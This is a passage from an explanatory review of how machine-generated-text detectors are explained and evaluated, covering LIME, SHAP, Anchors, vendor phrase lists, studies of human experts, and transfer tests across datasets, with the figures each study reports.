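With a threshold of 0.6, deleting one phrase would stop the text from being flagged as machine-generated under A and B, but not under C. Under D, deleting it would slightly raise the score, even though the phrase has a positive SHAP value.

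LIME's result depends on how it defines the neighborhood. For detector A, if all four versions of the text get equal weight, the best-fitting linear model also gives each phrase 0.4. If the version with neither phrase gets almost no weight, because it is furthest from the original, each phrase gets close to 0.7, which is the true effect of deleting one phrase. However, the two coefficients then add up to about 1.4, more than the detector's maximum score.

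### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a model's decisions with rules, partly because linear explanations mislead people about combinations of words. In their example, a model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, so a reader might expect it to make "This movie is not good" more positive too. The anchor is a rule that the model will call a sentence positive if it contains both "not" and "bad".

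An anchor is a set of words that is enough to keep a detector's verdict the same when the other words change. The method tests a set by keeping its words, varying the rest of the text, and counting how often the verdict stays the same. This share is the set's *precision*, and it has to reach a chosen level, which was 95% in the original paper. The search starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time, keeping the most precise candidates at each step. Among the sets that reach the chosen level, it prefers the one with the greatest *coverage*, which is the share of altered texts that contain its words.

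With a threshold of 0.6, the anchor for detector A would be the two phrases together, because the verdict still depends on the second phrase when only the first is fixed. For detector C, a single phrase would be enough. Anchors can therefore distinguish two detectors that have identical SHAP explanations, although an anchor doesn't show how much each word adds to the score.

Some verdicts have no useful anchor. If a text scores just above the threshold, almost any change can reverse the verdict, so the anchor may have to include most of the text. An anchor that lists every word is always valid but applies to no other text.

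### Damaged text as evidence

All three methods rely on a detector's scores for altered texts. This is a particular problem for detectors that judge how a text was written, because the alteration can change the evidence they use. Removing a few words from a film review usually leaves it clearly positive or negative, but the gaps may be a sign of human writing, since people leave out words by accident more often than chatbots do. Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words with random ones made texts look more human to the detectors they studied, probably because the texts became less coherent.

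In an extreme case, a detector might give a chatbot's 100-word answer a score of 0.95 and any damaged copy 0.65, whichever words are missing. SHAP would then divide the 0.30 difference equally, assigning 0.003 to every word, so "the" would get as much credit as "delve". This explanation would accurately describe how the detector responds to damage, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to know what was suspicious about the answer.

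Many programs replace each removed word with a special mask marker. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this lets arbitrary details of training affect the explanation. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain its score for "awful", the method would compare it with the score for the marker. But the marker never appeared in the classifier's training examples, so its score depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. Another classifier trained on the same words could get a different explanation just because those settings differed.

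Their remedy is to include masked copies in the training set, each with the same label as the original. Across six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy by just 0.7 points on average. But only a detector's developer can do this, and the explanation then applies to the retrained detector, not to the one that flagged the essay.

Another solution is to have a language model fill the gaps, so that the altered text stays fluent. But every altered copy then contains machine writing, which is what the detector is trained to detect. If a person wrote the original, the copies mix human and machine writing, and the score may change because of the new words rather than the loss of the old ones. Schoenegger's thesis compared deleting words, replacing them with spaces and masking them, and found no method that worked equally well for all three detectors it examined.

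### Checking explanations without an answer key

Schoenegger and colleagues put LIME, SHAP and Anchors through five automated tests, in a paper they revised in January 2026. They used 305 answers to questions, some by people and some by ChatGPT, each between 50 and 150 words long. The explanations concerned the verdicts of three detectors:

- a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the collection that the answers came from, which was 99% accurate
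- OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2, from 2019, which was 92% accurate
- DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector that measures how much less probable a text becomes under a language model when another model rewrites parts of it, and which was 74% accurate in a reduced, faster version

Nobody knows the true reasons for a neural detector's decision, so the researchers created cases in which they could at least guess the right explanation. For the *pointing game*, they joined random sentences from different answers into mixed documents. If a detector classified such a document as machine-generated, the sentences by ChatGPT were presumably responsible. An explanation from LIME or SHAP was counted as correct when its highest-ranked word came from a sentence whose source matched the detector's classification. Anchors produces a rule instead of ranking words, so its score was the share of words in the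 rule that came from matching sentences.

| Pointing game | Fine-tuned on these answers | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | DetectGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Anchors | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| Random ranking | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 | 0.546 |

SHAP did clearly better than chance, and Anchors did slightly better than chance. LIME did no better than a random ranking on average, and it did worse than random with OpenAI's detector.

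The random row also helps check the test itself, because it estimates how much of each mixed document belonged to the class the detector chose. For OpenAI's detector, this was slightly less than half of the words, so its verdicts evidently didn't just follow the more common kind of writing. They may have depended partly on the odd jumps between unrelated sentences, in which case no single word was the right answer.

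In the *word-removal test*, the researchers masked the words that each method considered most important and measured how often the verdict changed. For texts that a detector had originally classified correctly, masking ten words lowered accuracy by this much:

| Words masked | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten random words | 51.2 |
| SHAP's top ten | 50.4 |
| LIME's top ten | 46.9 |
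| Up to ten from the anchor | 28.3 |

Masking ten random words affected the detector as much as masking the ten that SHAP ranked highest. The test can't show whether the methods picked the wrong words or whether masking any ten words in such a short text disturbs a detector so much that their position hardly matters. The low figure for Anchors is less of a failure, because an anchor only has to be sufficient for the verdict, and the rest of the text may be sufficient too.

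Detectors were originally wrong in 105 cases, most of them involving DetectGPT. Masking the anchor's words corrected all of these verdicts, compared with 75.1% for random masking, 62.3% for SHAP and 57.3% for LIME.

Hase and colleagues got similarly discouraging results on other classification tasks, where they compared several methods of finding the words that matter most, including LIME and Anchors. Only their own search method, which directly tries out different selections of words, consistently beat a random search that used the same amount of computation.

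### Explaining the same text again

The remaining three tests concern stability. Schoenegger and colleagues used each method to explain every verdict five times and measured how closely the explanations agreed. They then had a language model replace a single word without changing the verdict, and compared the explanations for the rest of the text before and after the replacement. Both results are on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

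In the last test, a language model repeatedly replaced the end of a text until the detector reversed its verdict. Since only the ending had changed, the new ending should get more credit for the new verdict than either the old ending or the beginning that both versions shared.

| | SHAP | LIME | Anchors | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
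| Agreement after a one-word change | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| New ending gets more credit than the old one | 79.9% | 59.8% | 51.2% | 48.6% |
| New ending gets more credit than the beginning | 77.4% | 58.7% | 28.9% | 49.8% |

LIME and Anchors gave inconsistent explanations when run more than once on the same text. A student who asked twice why a detector had flagged an essay could get two largely different lists of words, even though the essay, the detector and the score were the same.

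Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME in 2016 as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies its random sampling as a source of uncertainty. LIME might also have done better here with more altered copies. To keep its running time close to SHAP's, Schoenegger and colleagues used only 1,000 for the RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, instead of the default 5,000.

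Anchors ran under even tighter limits because the normal search often failed to finish within an hour. The researchers lowered the required precision to 75%, allowed 200 samples per candidate rule, and changed at most 20% of the words in each copy. Changes this small may often leave the verdict the same, whichever words are kept fixed. If a detector kept its verdict in 80% of the altered copies regardless of which words were fixed, any single word would meet the 75% threshold and qualify as an anchor.

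SHAP was the most repeatable method partly because its Partition Explainer divides a text into groups by a fixed procedure, with no random draws. With the two RoBERTa detectors, it therefore produced exactly the same explanation every time. Its average agreement across the three detectors fell to 0.695 only because DetectGPT makes random rewrites and doesn't always give the same text the same score. That average implies an agreement of about 0.09 for DetectGPT. Repeatability doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a program that always named the first word of a text as the most important would also be perfectly repeatable.

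LIME's results illustrate how much random draws matter. Its explanations were more consistent when one word of the text changed between runs than when the text stayed the same. Schoenegger's thesis suggests this happened because the program reset its random number generator before each explanation in the one-word test, so LIME removed similar selections of words each time.

The other tests are better evidence for SHAP, since a fixed procedure alone wouldn't lead it to the new ending. But the test in the last row could penalize a correct explanation. If the beginning contained one phrase of detector A's pair and the new ending contained the other, a correct explanation would credit both phrases equally, although only the second was new.

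### What these tests leave open

Schoenegger and colleagues recommend SHAP to researchers inspecting a model or dataset. They advise against showing any of these explanations to untrained users, partly because no method made participants in their user study significantly better at predicting a detector's decisions.

The newest of the three detectors dates from 2023, and the machine texts were answers from an early version of ChatGPT. Current detectors have larger networks and more varied training texts, so they may respond quite differently to masked words. Pangram 4 also adjusts its labels according to the surrounding text, so masking a word in one sentence could change the label of the next.

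The answers were also short. A 1,500-word essay has at least ten times as many words that could receive credit, so 1,000 altered copies would provide much less information about each word. Each copy also requires another run of the detector. One explanation took about 30 seconds with the RoBERTa models, which are small by current standards. Users of a commercial detector might have to pay for each run.

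### What attribution cannot establish

The four detectors with identical explanations illustrate a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP's credits need not help predict how changing the input will change the score.

Suppose SHAP gives average sentence length a credit of +0.3 toward a machine verdict, and the writer wants to know whether shorter sentences would lower the score. Models with this same credit can differ on whether shorter sentences lower the score or raise it. If the writer knows only the credit and must allow for every possible model, no way of interpreting it is guaranteed to beat a guess.

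SHAP compares the text with a baseline, which can include very different texts. The credit it assigns therefore depends partly on how the model handles those texts, while the writer wants to know the effect of small edits to this one. A flexible model can change how it responds to small edits and offset that change in how it handles very different texts, leaving the credit unchanged.

The theorem has assumptions about the method, the input and the model:

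- The credits must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. If the model simply adds separate contributions from its inputs, each input must get the credit its own contribution would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which follows the slope of the score along a path from the baseline to the input.
- The input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.
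- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the text with many kinds of behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models aren't, and for them SHAP's credits are a reliable guide.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribes any particular detector. Training might produce only models for which the credits are informative. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

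They didn't test text, and their proof doesn't directly apply to it. They write that the proof could be extended to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but explanations of text detectors usually give each word only two values, present or missing. Still, the two-phrase example also needs only those two values, and in that example a credit of 0.4 was compatible with a large fall in the score, a small fall or a rise.

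*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make separate credits fail. It proposes giving credit to groups instead. For detector A, such an explanation could assign 0.1 to each phrase on its own and 0.6 to the pair, which describes the detector completely. The right groups are hard to find, however, because a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and many more larger combinations.

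Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether any of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, affects the output. The check would give no false alarms and have at least a 90% chance of finding a real effect. This assumes that the output can't change too abruptly.

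Finding out whether an essay would still be flagged without a certain phrase may take much less computation. The writer can rephrase the sentence by hand and run the detector once more, which avoids both the mask marker and the machine-written filler. But this answers only that question, and checking every combination of 20 phrases would take more than a million runs.

### Why those words?

Even a completely reliable list of influential words would not explain why those words affected the detector's decision. Dugan and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that applied LIME and SHAP to detectors. If "however" tops the list, the reason may be that chatbots overuse the word, that it opens a sentence, or that it is part of a formal tone throughout the essay. The list would look the same in all three cases, though each would call for a different response from a teacher.

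Some causes of a detector's decision aren't located in any particular word. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image by hiding patches of it, but the sepia tone covers the whole image, so no single patch explains the label. An even sentence rhythm is spread over a text in the same way, and if a detector relied on it, LIME would still return ten words as the explanation.

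In practice, the people who read the lists supply the reasons. In one paper in Schoenegger's survey, researchers looked at the words SHAP highlighted in restaurant reviews and concluded that ChatGPT tends to describe restaurants in general terms, while people describe what happened to them. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) similarly interprets a DistilBERT detector's score for a machine-written news report about a fictionalized "Cowboys for Trump" trial. The detector gave the report a 0.02% chance of being machine-generated. From the words SHAP highlighted, the researchers concluded that the detector associates text dense with specific names and a lively narrative style with human journalism.

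That reading is plausible, but the same highlights could come from a detector that had merely seen similar names in the human half of its training set. To help separate the two explanations, the researchers could replace the names with invented ones that are just as specific. If the score stayed low, specificity would be the better explanation.

Some newer systems present attribution results as ordinary sentences. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) describes one that inserts the highlighted words into templates and another that passes SHAP values to a language model, which writes an explanation. The detector contributes only the scores used to compute the attributions. Any account of why the words matter comes from the template or the language model, though the result may read like a reason.

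## Studies of people who are given reasons

A plausible explanation of a detector's decision may not help the person reading it, and researchers have used two kinds of study to test whether it does. In one, people predict what a detector will decide about a text, which shows whether they have learned how it behaves. In the other, they judge whether the detector's decision is correct, which is closer to what a teacher with a flagged essay has to do.

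### Predicting a detector's verdicts

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a study of the first kind with 36 students who had a background in computer science. Of these, 27 had never worked with explanation methods. Each student saw verdicts by one of the three detectors from the automated tests, with explanations by SHAP, LIME or Anchors, which made nine groups of four. Everyone went through the same steps:

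1. Read 18 texts with the detector's verdicts.
2. Predict the detector's verdicts on 18 other texts.
3. Read the first 18 texts again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the verdicts on the other 18 texts again.

The students had to predict the detector's decision, even if they thought it would be wrong. To give them a fair chance, the researchers matched each text in the first set with one in the second that had a similar explanation. Each accuracy below combines the three detectors and is based on 216 predictions by 12 people. The last column shows how strongly students agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that they understood why the detector made its decision.

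| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p | Understood why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.551 | 3.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations made no difference. The rise was five correct predictions for SHAP and one for Anchors, so either could easily be due to chance. After seeing LIME's explanations, students got 21 more predictions wrong than before. Yet they rated LIME highest on all three questions, including whether its explanations would help them predict the detector's decisions.

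The four students who saw LIME's explanations of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector gave the highest ratings of any group, but their accuracy fell the most, from 49 correct predictions out of 72 to 41. LIME had also done worse than a random ranking on this detector in the pointing game.

The evidence that LIME does harm is weaker than the p-value suggests. The calculation treats the 216 predictions as independent, but one false rule could lead a student to get several texts wrong. Accuracy fell with all three detectors, but the fall was not statistically significant in any single group. The study also had no group that predicted twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may come from making a second attempt. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from SHAP.

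LIME's explanations were also shorter, listing only ten words, while SHAP colored every word in the text. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the mismatch between LIME's ratings and its results. People can more easily turn ten words into a rule, whether or not the rule is right. Giving another group only SHAP's top ten words would help separate the effect of length from that of the method.

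### Phrase lists that come from somewhere else

Companies that sell detectors often show reasons that anyone can understand, but many of these don't come from the classifier. *Introducing Pangram's AI Phrases* (Masrour, 2025) describes a typical case. After Pangram classified a document as AI-generated, a second scan searched it for overused phrases such as "complex tapestry", which the company had found separately by counting word sequences in its human and machine texts.

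Masrour presents the phrases as a way to understand why Pangram may have flagged a text. But the scan began only after the verdict, so its results can't have affected the score. The tool doesn't check whether the classifier responded to the same phrases.

GPTZero, a detector popular with teachers (unrelated to ZeroGPT), has a similar feature. Its *Discover the most common AI vocabulary words* ranks phrases by how much more often they appear in AI documents than in human ones, based on 3.3 million texts. The company acknowledges that replacing a listed phrase only sometimes changes the AI score, and that a text containing such phrases can still be scored as human.

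A phrase's frequency ratio is calculated from a collection of texts, so it does not show how much the phrase affected the network's score for one of them. Chen reports in *10 Phrases Most Overused by AI* that "play a significant role in shaping" and its variants are 182 times as common in AI text. If an essay already scores 0.99 because of its even rhythm and formal tone, that phrase can add almost nothing to the score. A phrase can also be common in AI text because of the subjects the texts cover. Pangram's *Most common AI phrases* includes "change", "climate" and "community", which a student writing about climate change could hardly avoid.

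Schmalz and Tack (2025), in *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, tested how well the lists work as evidence on their own. They collected 245 phrases that GPTZero had published between October 2024 and March 2025, and looked for them in 1,000 essays each by students, ChatGPT and Claude. Only 98 of the phrases appeared at all. They then trained simple classifiers that checked which phrases, or which words of any kind, an essay contained:

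| Essays to separate from the students' | Accuracy with GPTZero's phrases | Accuracy with all words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's | 75.5% | 92.9% |
| Claude's | 52.2% | 88.9% |

Using only the phrases, the classifier missed 41% of ChatGPT's essays and wrongly flagged about 8% of the students'. It did hardly better than guessing on Claude's essays.

The published counts suggest why. Phrases with very high ratios of AI to human use tend to be rare. GPTZero rated "provides valuable insights" as 464 times as common in AI text, but ChatGPT used it only 19 times in 1,000 essays. "Fostering" ranked last of the 245 entries, yet ChatGPT used it more than any other, 226 times, compared with 13 for Claude and 10 for the students. The ratios also vary with the kind of text. Chen reports that "remarked" is 18 times as common in AI text, but in these essays the students used it twice, Claude once and ChatGPT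 never.

Schmalz and Tack tested the lists, not GPTZero's detector, so their results don't show what drives its scores. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined the detector's verdicts more directly. At the time, GPTZero displayed six measurements with each verdict, including readability, perplexity and average sentence length. Ji and colleagues trained four simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from these measurements, and none reached 80% accuracy. A more flexible classifier might have done better, but the detector very probably used information it didn't display. In one of the paper's examples, GPTZero rated all six measurements "Medium" and still classified the text as AI.

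GPTZero has since added explanations in sentences. Thomas, in *Introducing Natural Language Explanations in Advanced Scan*, describes how the company extracted features such as "Robotic Formality" from human and machine texts, then trained a classifier on those features alone. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so the features do separate the two kinds of text, but this does not show that the main detector uses them. Thomas calls them "potential contributing reasons". GPTZero later began marking ten writing habits, such as grouping everything in threes, which it took from a Wikipedia guide. Thomas writes in *Introducing AI Patterns* that these habits do not prove AI authorship.

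GPTZero's colored sentence highlights, by contrast, come from tests of the detector. Adam writes in *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate* that the company analyzes variations of each sentence within a stretch of several hundred tokens. The highlights share the limits of other attribution methods, and GPTZero warns on a support page that sentences without a highlight can still affect the result. Goldfarb writes in *Inside Our New 'Compare with AI Text' Tool* that the reasons for a verdict are much harder to uncover than the score, because what the model has learned doesn't necessarily match familiar ideas such as triteness.

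### Similar passages as evidence

Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *ExaGPT*, avoid this gap by building a detector that calculates its score from the evidence it displays. ExaGPT compares a new text with a store of texts whose origin is known:

1. For every run of 1 to 20 tokens in the new text, it finds the ten most similar runs in the store.
2. It gives each run a score, which is the share of those ten matches that a language model wrote.
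3. It divides the text into runs that don't overlap, preferring long runs with close matches.
4. It averages the scores of the chosen runs and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold.

If a text divides into four runs with 9, 8, 4 and 7 machine-written matches, its score is 0.7. A reader can point to any run to see its ten matches and their origins. A neural network, BERT, still determines which passages count as similar, and readers can't see how it does so, but they can judge the similarity for themselves. In one example, a phrase giving a novel's publication year and the start of its plot mostly matched machine-written summaries of other works. Someone who knows that people summarize novels in the same way might give those matches little weight.

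Koike and colleagues tested ExaGPT on equal numbers of human and machine texts, with thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. Its average accuracy was 92.7% for texts by ChatGPT, 92.3% for GPT-4 and 70.8% for Dolly-v2, an open model. Accuracy depends heavily on the stored texts that ExaGPT uses for comparison. When the store held only Wikipedia articles, accuracy on GPT-4's how-to guides was 53.3%.

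ExaGPT's reported 24-point lead over a fine-tuned RoBERTa on ChatGPT's texts is doubtful. On the how-to guides, RoBERTa had an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 but an accuracy of only 50%, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same verdict. With an AUROC that high, RoBERTa must be able to catch at least 95% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, which would make it about 97% accurate. The low accuracy probably comes from a badly placed threshold, so these results don't show that ExaGPT, the readable detector, was better.

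Koike and colleagues tested whether the passages help people by having four students and researchers in language technology check 96 verdicts from each of four detectors. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would give about 48 correct answers.

| Detector | Evidence shown | Verdicts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT | Similar passages | 59 of 96 (61.5%) |
| Logistic regression | Word probabilities | 55 of 96 (57.3%) |
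| DNA-GPT | Overlaps with text a model generates from the same opening | 51 of 96 (53.1%) |
| RoBERTa | SHAP values | 46 of 96 (47.9%) |

ExaGPT came first, but only four answers ahead of the logistic regression. Even its lead over RoBERTa with SHAP falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, if we treat the answers as independent. The participants were specialists, and Koike and colleagues say it is unclear whether other readers would benefit.

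A success rate of 61.5% would be too low to improve on an accurate detector. If a detector is 92.7% accurate and a reader correctly judges 61.5% of both its right and wrong verdicts, then out of 1,000 verdicts the reader would notice 45 of the 73 wrong ones but reject 357 of the 927 right ones. The reader would make 385 mistakes, compared with 73 for someone who accepted every verdict.

### Contributions turned into prose

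Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, describe a system that explains its decisions in ordinary sentences. It feeds 22 features into an XGBoost classifier. Fifteen measure style and readability, six measure how predictable individual sentences are to a language model, and the last is the score of a separate neural detector. SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed, and one of Google's Gemma language models turns the strongest contributions into a short explanation. On texts from the RAID collection, the classifier had an F1 of 96.9 and wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts.

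Two other language models then judged 500 of the explanations. To count as faithful, an explanation had to report the features' values and directions correctly, agree with the verdict, add no unsupported claims and avoid saying who really wrote the text. One judge, also a Gemma model, passed 98.6% of the explanations. The other passed 94.5% of the 454 for which it gave a usable answer. The two disagreed on 28 of the 454 explanations they both rated, and they almost never failed the same one.

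These percentages measure whether the prose matches the evidence that the writing model received. That evidence includes the neural detector's score, which had the second-largest average influence on the verdicts, but not the reasons for that score. "The neural detector gave this text a high score" would therefore count as faithful, although it doesn't explain why the detector gave that score. The judges also took the SHAP values as given, so an explanation could be rated faithful even if the values it summarizes are a poor guide to what would happen when a writer edits the text.

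The website has a panel that subtracts the contributions of chosen features from the score, and a warning that this doesn't predict what the classifier would output if those features changed. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues haven't tested whether any of this helps users judge a text.

*Show, Don't TELL* presents a detector called TELL that generates its own reasons. It is a fine-tuned language model that marks passages, comments on each one and gives a verdict. It had an AUROC of 0.927, and its explanations won an average of 72.3% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. But in some training examples, the developers inserted the correct answer before TELL wrote its comments. This may have taught it to write convincing reasons for an answer it already had, which a high rating for plausibility wouldn't reveal.

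### People who explain their own verdicts

Some people can detect machine text themselves and explain how they recognized it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read nonfiction articles in English. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of reasons.

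The first trial used 60 articles. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-generated articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. They were still confident, rating their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. A fifth reader, who edited machine-generated text every day, got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well.

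These five experts read 300 articles in total, without training or feedback. The machine articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Some were paraphrased, and o1-pro wrote others under instructions to disguise its style. The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one article, a machine text labeled human. Of the commercial detectors tested, only Pangram came close. With a setting designed for disguised text, it caught as many machine articles as the experts did, but wrongly flagged four of the 150 human ones.

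Individual experts were less reliable. The best caught 97% of the machine-generated articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones, while the weakest caught 59%. Five people are also too few to show how common this skill is among frequent users, and the newest model whose text they judged dates from late 2024.

The experts' reasons covered much more than vocabulary:

| Type of cue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of machine writing |
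|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also", lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes, few dashes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, with no surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation |

A teacher can check such reasons against the text, for instance by comparing the quotations. But a cue that works for one model may fail for another. The weakest expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, so caught only five of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. Experts also mistook human articles for machine-generated ones because of words such as "delve".

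In the study by Ji and colleagues, readers could also leave a text undecided. Three students who co-wrote the study sorted 200 texts, half of them by ChatGPT, as human, machine or undecided. At first they agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance. After discussing the texts, they labelled 106 as human or machine, all correctly. They left the other 94 undecided, including 79 of the 100 machine texts.

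People's stated reasons may be incomplete too. Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' cues into a guidebook, gave it to o1-pro, and told it to write articles that a reader following the guidebook would not detect. The experts' majority vote still caught all 30 articles. GPT-4o, told to use the same guidebook for detection, caught one. The experts may have noticed things they hadn't written down, or GPT-4o may have applied their advice badly.

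## Tests on unfamiliar topics and new models

Lists of influential words and the reasons people give do not show whether a detector has learned to recognize machine writing in general or only the machine texts in its training set. To investigate this, researchers train a detector on one collection, test it on another with different topics, sources or language models, and measure how far its accuracy falls. They do not need to explain any single verdict. Testing on held-out texts from the original collection is not enough, because any shortcut the detector learned in training works just as well on them.

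### A mark that stands in for authorship

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers from a chatbot that puts asterisks around important words to make them bold. The developer also collects 1,000 human answers from a website that removes all formatting. The training set then looks like this:

| | With asterisks | Without asterisks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 1,000 | 0 |
| Human texts | 0 | 1,000 |

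A detector that checks only for asterisks classifies all 2,000 texts correctly. One that relies on style might classify 97% correctly, so training favors the asterisks. Once the network uses them to score every text close to 0 or 1, further training hardly changes it. More texts from the same two sources wouldn't help, because two cells of the table would stay empty.

The developer then tries the asterisk detector on 200 machine texts and 200 human ones from a forum. Asterisks appear in 60 of the machine texts and 20 of the human ones, so the detector catches 30% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. The developer can see from the drop in accuracy that something is wrong, but not which cue is responsible. To test whether it is the asterisks, the developer can delete them from machine texts, add them to human ones, and check whether the verdicts flip.

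A detector can pass a transfer test and still rely on a shortcut. If the second collection also paired formatted chatbot answers with human answers stripped of formatting, the asterisk detector would score 100% again.

Real collections can contain weaker versions of this problem. In the PAN-CLEF training set described by Bevendorff and colleagues, human and machine texts are almost equally common in fiction, but machines wrote 80% of the essays and news articles. A detector that learned only to tell fiction from nonfiction could therefore guess the label more accurately than chance. The human fiction also dates from the nineteenth century, so a detector could treat old-fashioned wording as a sign of human authorship.

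### Thirty named features on two collections

Pudasaini and colleagues ran transfer tests on feature-based detectors in March 2026. For each of two collections, PAN-CLEF and COLING, they repeatedly removed the least useful of their 38 named features until 30 remained. They then trained four kinds of classifier on each collection, including a support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

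On PAN-CLEF, the SVM did best, with an F1 of 97.34. The leading entry in the PAN contest, a fine-tuned language model, scored 98.90. These figures seem to come from different tests. The SVM's error rates match 77 false positives and 47 false negatives on PAN's public validation set, while the contest entry was scored on a hidden test set with disguised texts and unfamiliar language models. PAN reports that its own word-frequency baseline scored 98.0 on the validation set and 90.4 on the hidden one. The SVM's result therefore doesn't show that it would have come close to winning.

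The table gives the F1 scores for all the transfer tests. The last row shows the score a detector would get by flagging every text as machine-generated, calculated from the proportions of human and machine texts in each test set.

| | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
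| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Flagging everything | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

All four PAN-trained detectors did much worse on COLING, and XGBoost fell furthest, from 96.94 to 67.23. The COLING-trained detectors scored about as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that detectors may learn more widely useful cues from COLING's greater variety, or that COLING may be a harder collection, so detectors trained on it had less accuracy to lose.

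The last row makes the detectors look weaker. None of the PAN-trained detectors did as well on COLING as flagging every text would have. Of the COLING-trained detectors, only logistic regression clearly beat that baseline on PAN, by 4.4 points. XGBoost and the random forest beat it by less than two points, and the SVM fell just short. Even on COLING, the random forest trained on it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). Pudasaini and colleagues rank its F1 seventh in the COLING contest, but the contest used macro-F1, and their counts give the random forest a macro-F1 of only about 60.

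### A weak detector or a hard collection?

A fairer way to measure how much performance a detector loses on unfamiliar texts is to compare it, on those texts, with a detector trained on the collection they come from. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this difference in performance to compare detectors trained on the output of different language models.

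Comparing each transferred detector with one trained on the target dataset nearly reverses the table's result. The PAN-trained SVM lost almost 21 points when it moved to COLING, but an SVM trained on COLING did only 0.2 points better there, so nearly all of the fall came from how poorly this method works on COLING. Transfer did lower XGBoost's score, by 11.3 points. The COLING-trained detectors' scores didn't fall when they moved to PAN, but they transferred badly, scoring between 12.6 and 19.3 points below the PAN-trained detectors there.

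The random forest trained on these 30 features was about 71% accurate on COLING, but a RoBERTa model fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues was 96.2% accurate on COLING's development set, which shares its sources with the training data. Pudasaini and colleagues' sample of 10,000 texts probably came from the same sources, since 62.8% of its texts were machine-generated, close to the development set's 62.4% and well above the official test set's 53.1%. The RoBERTa model must have used information that the 30 features don't capture, though some of it may have been shortcuts.

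### What the features revealed

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested two of their detectors on machine texts from three language models released after both collections were made. The figures are the shares of texts that each detector missed:

| Language model | Texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
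| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

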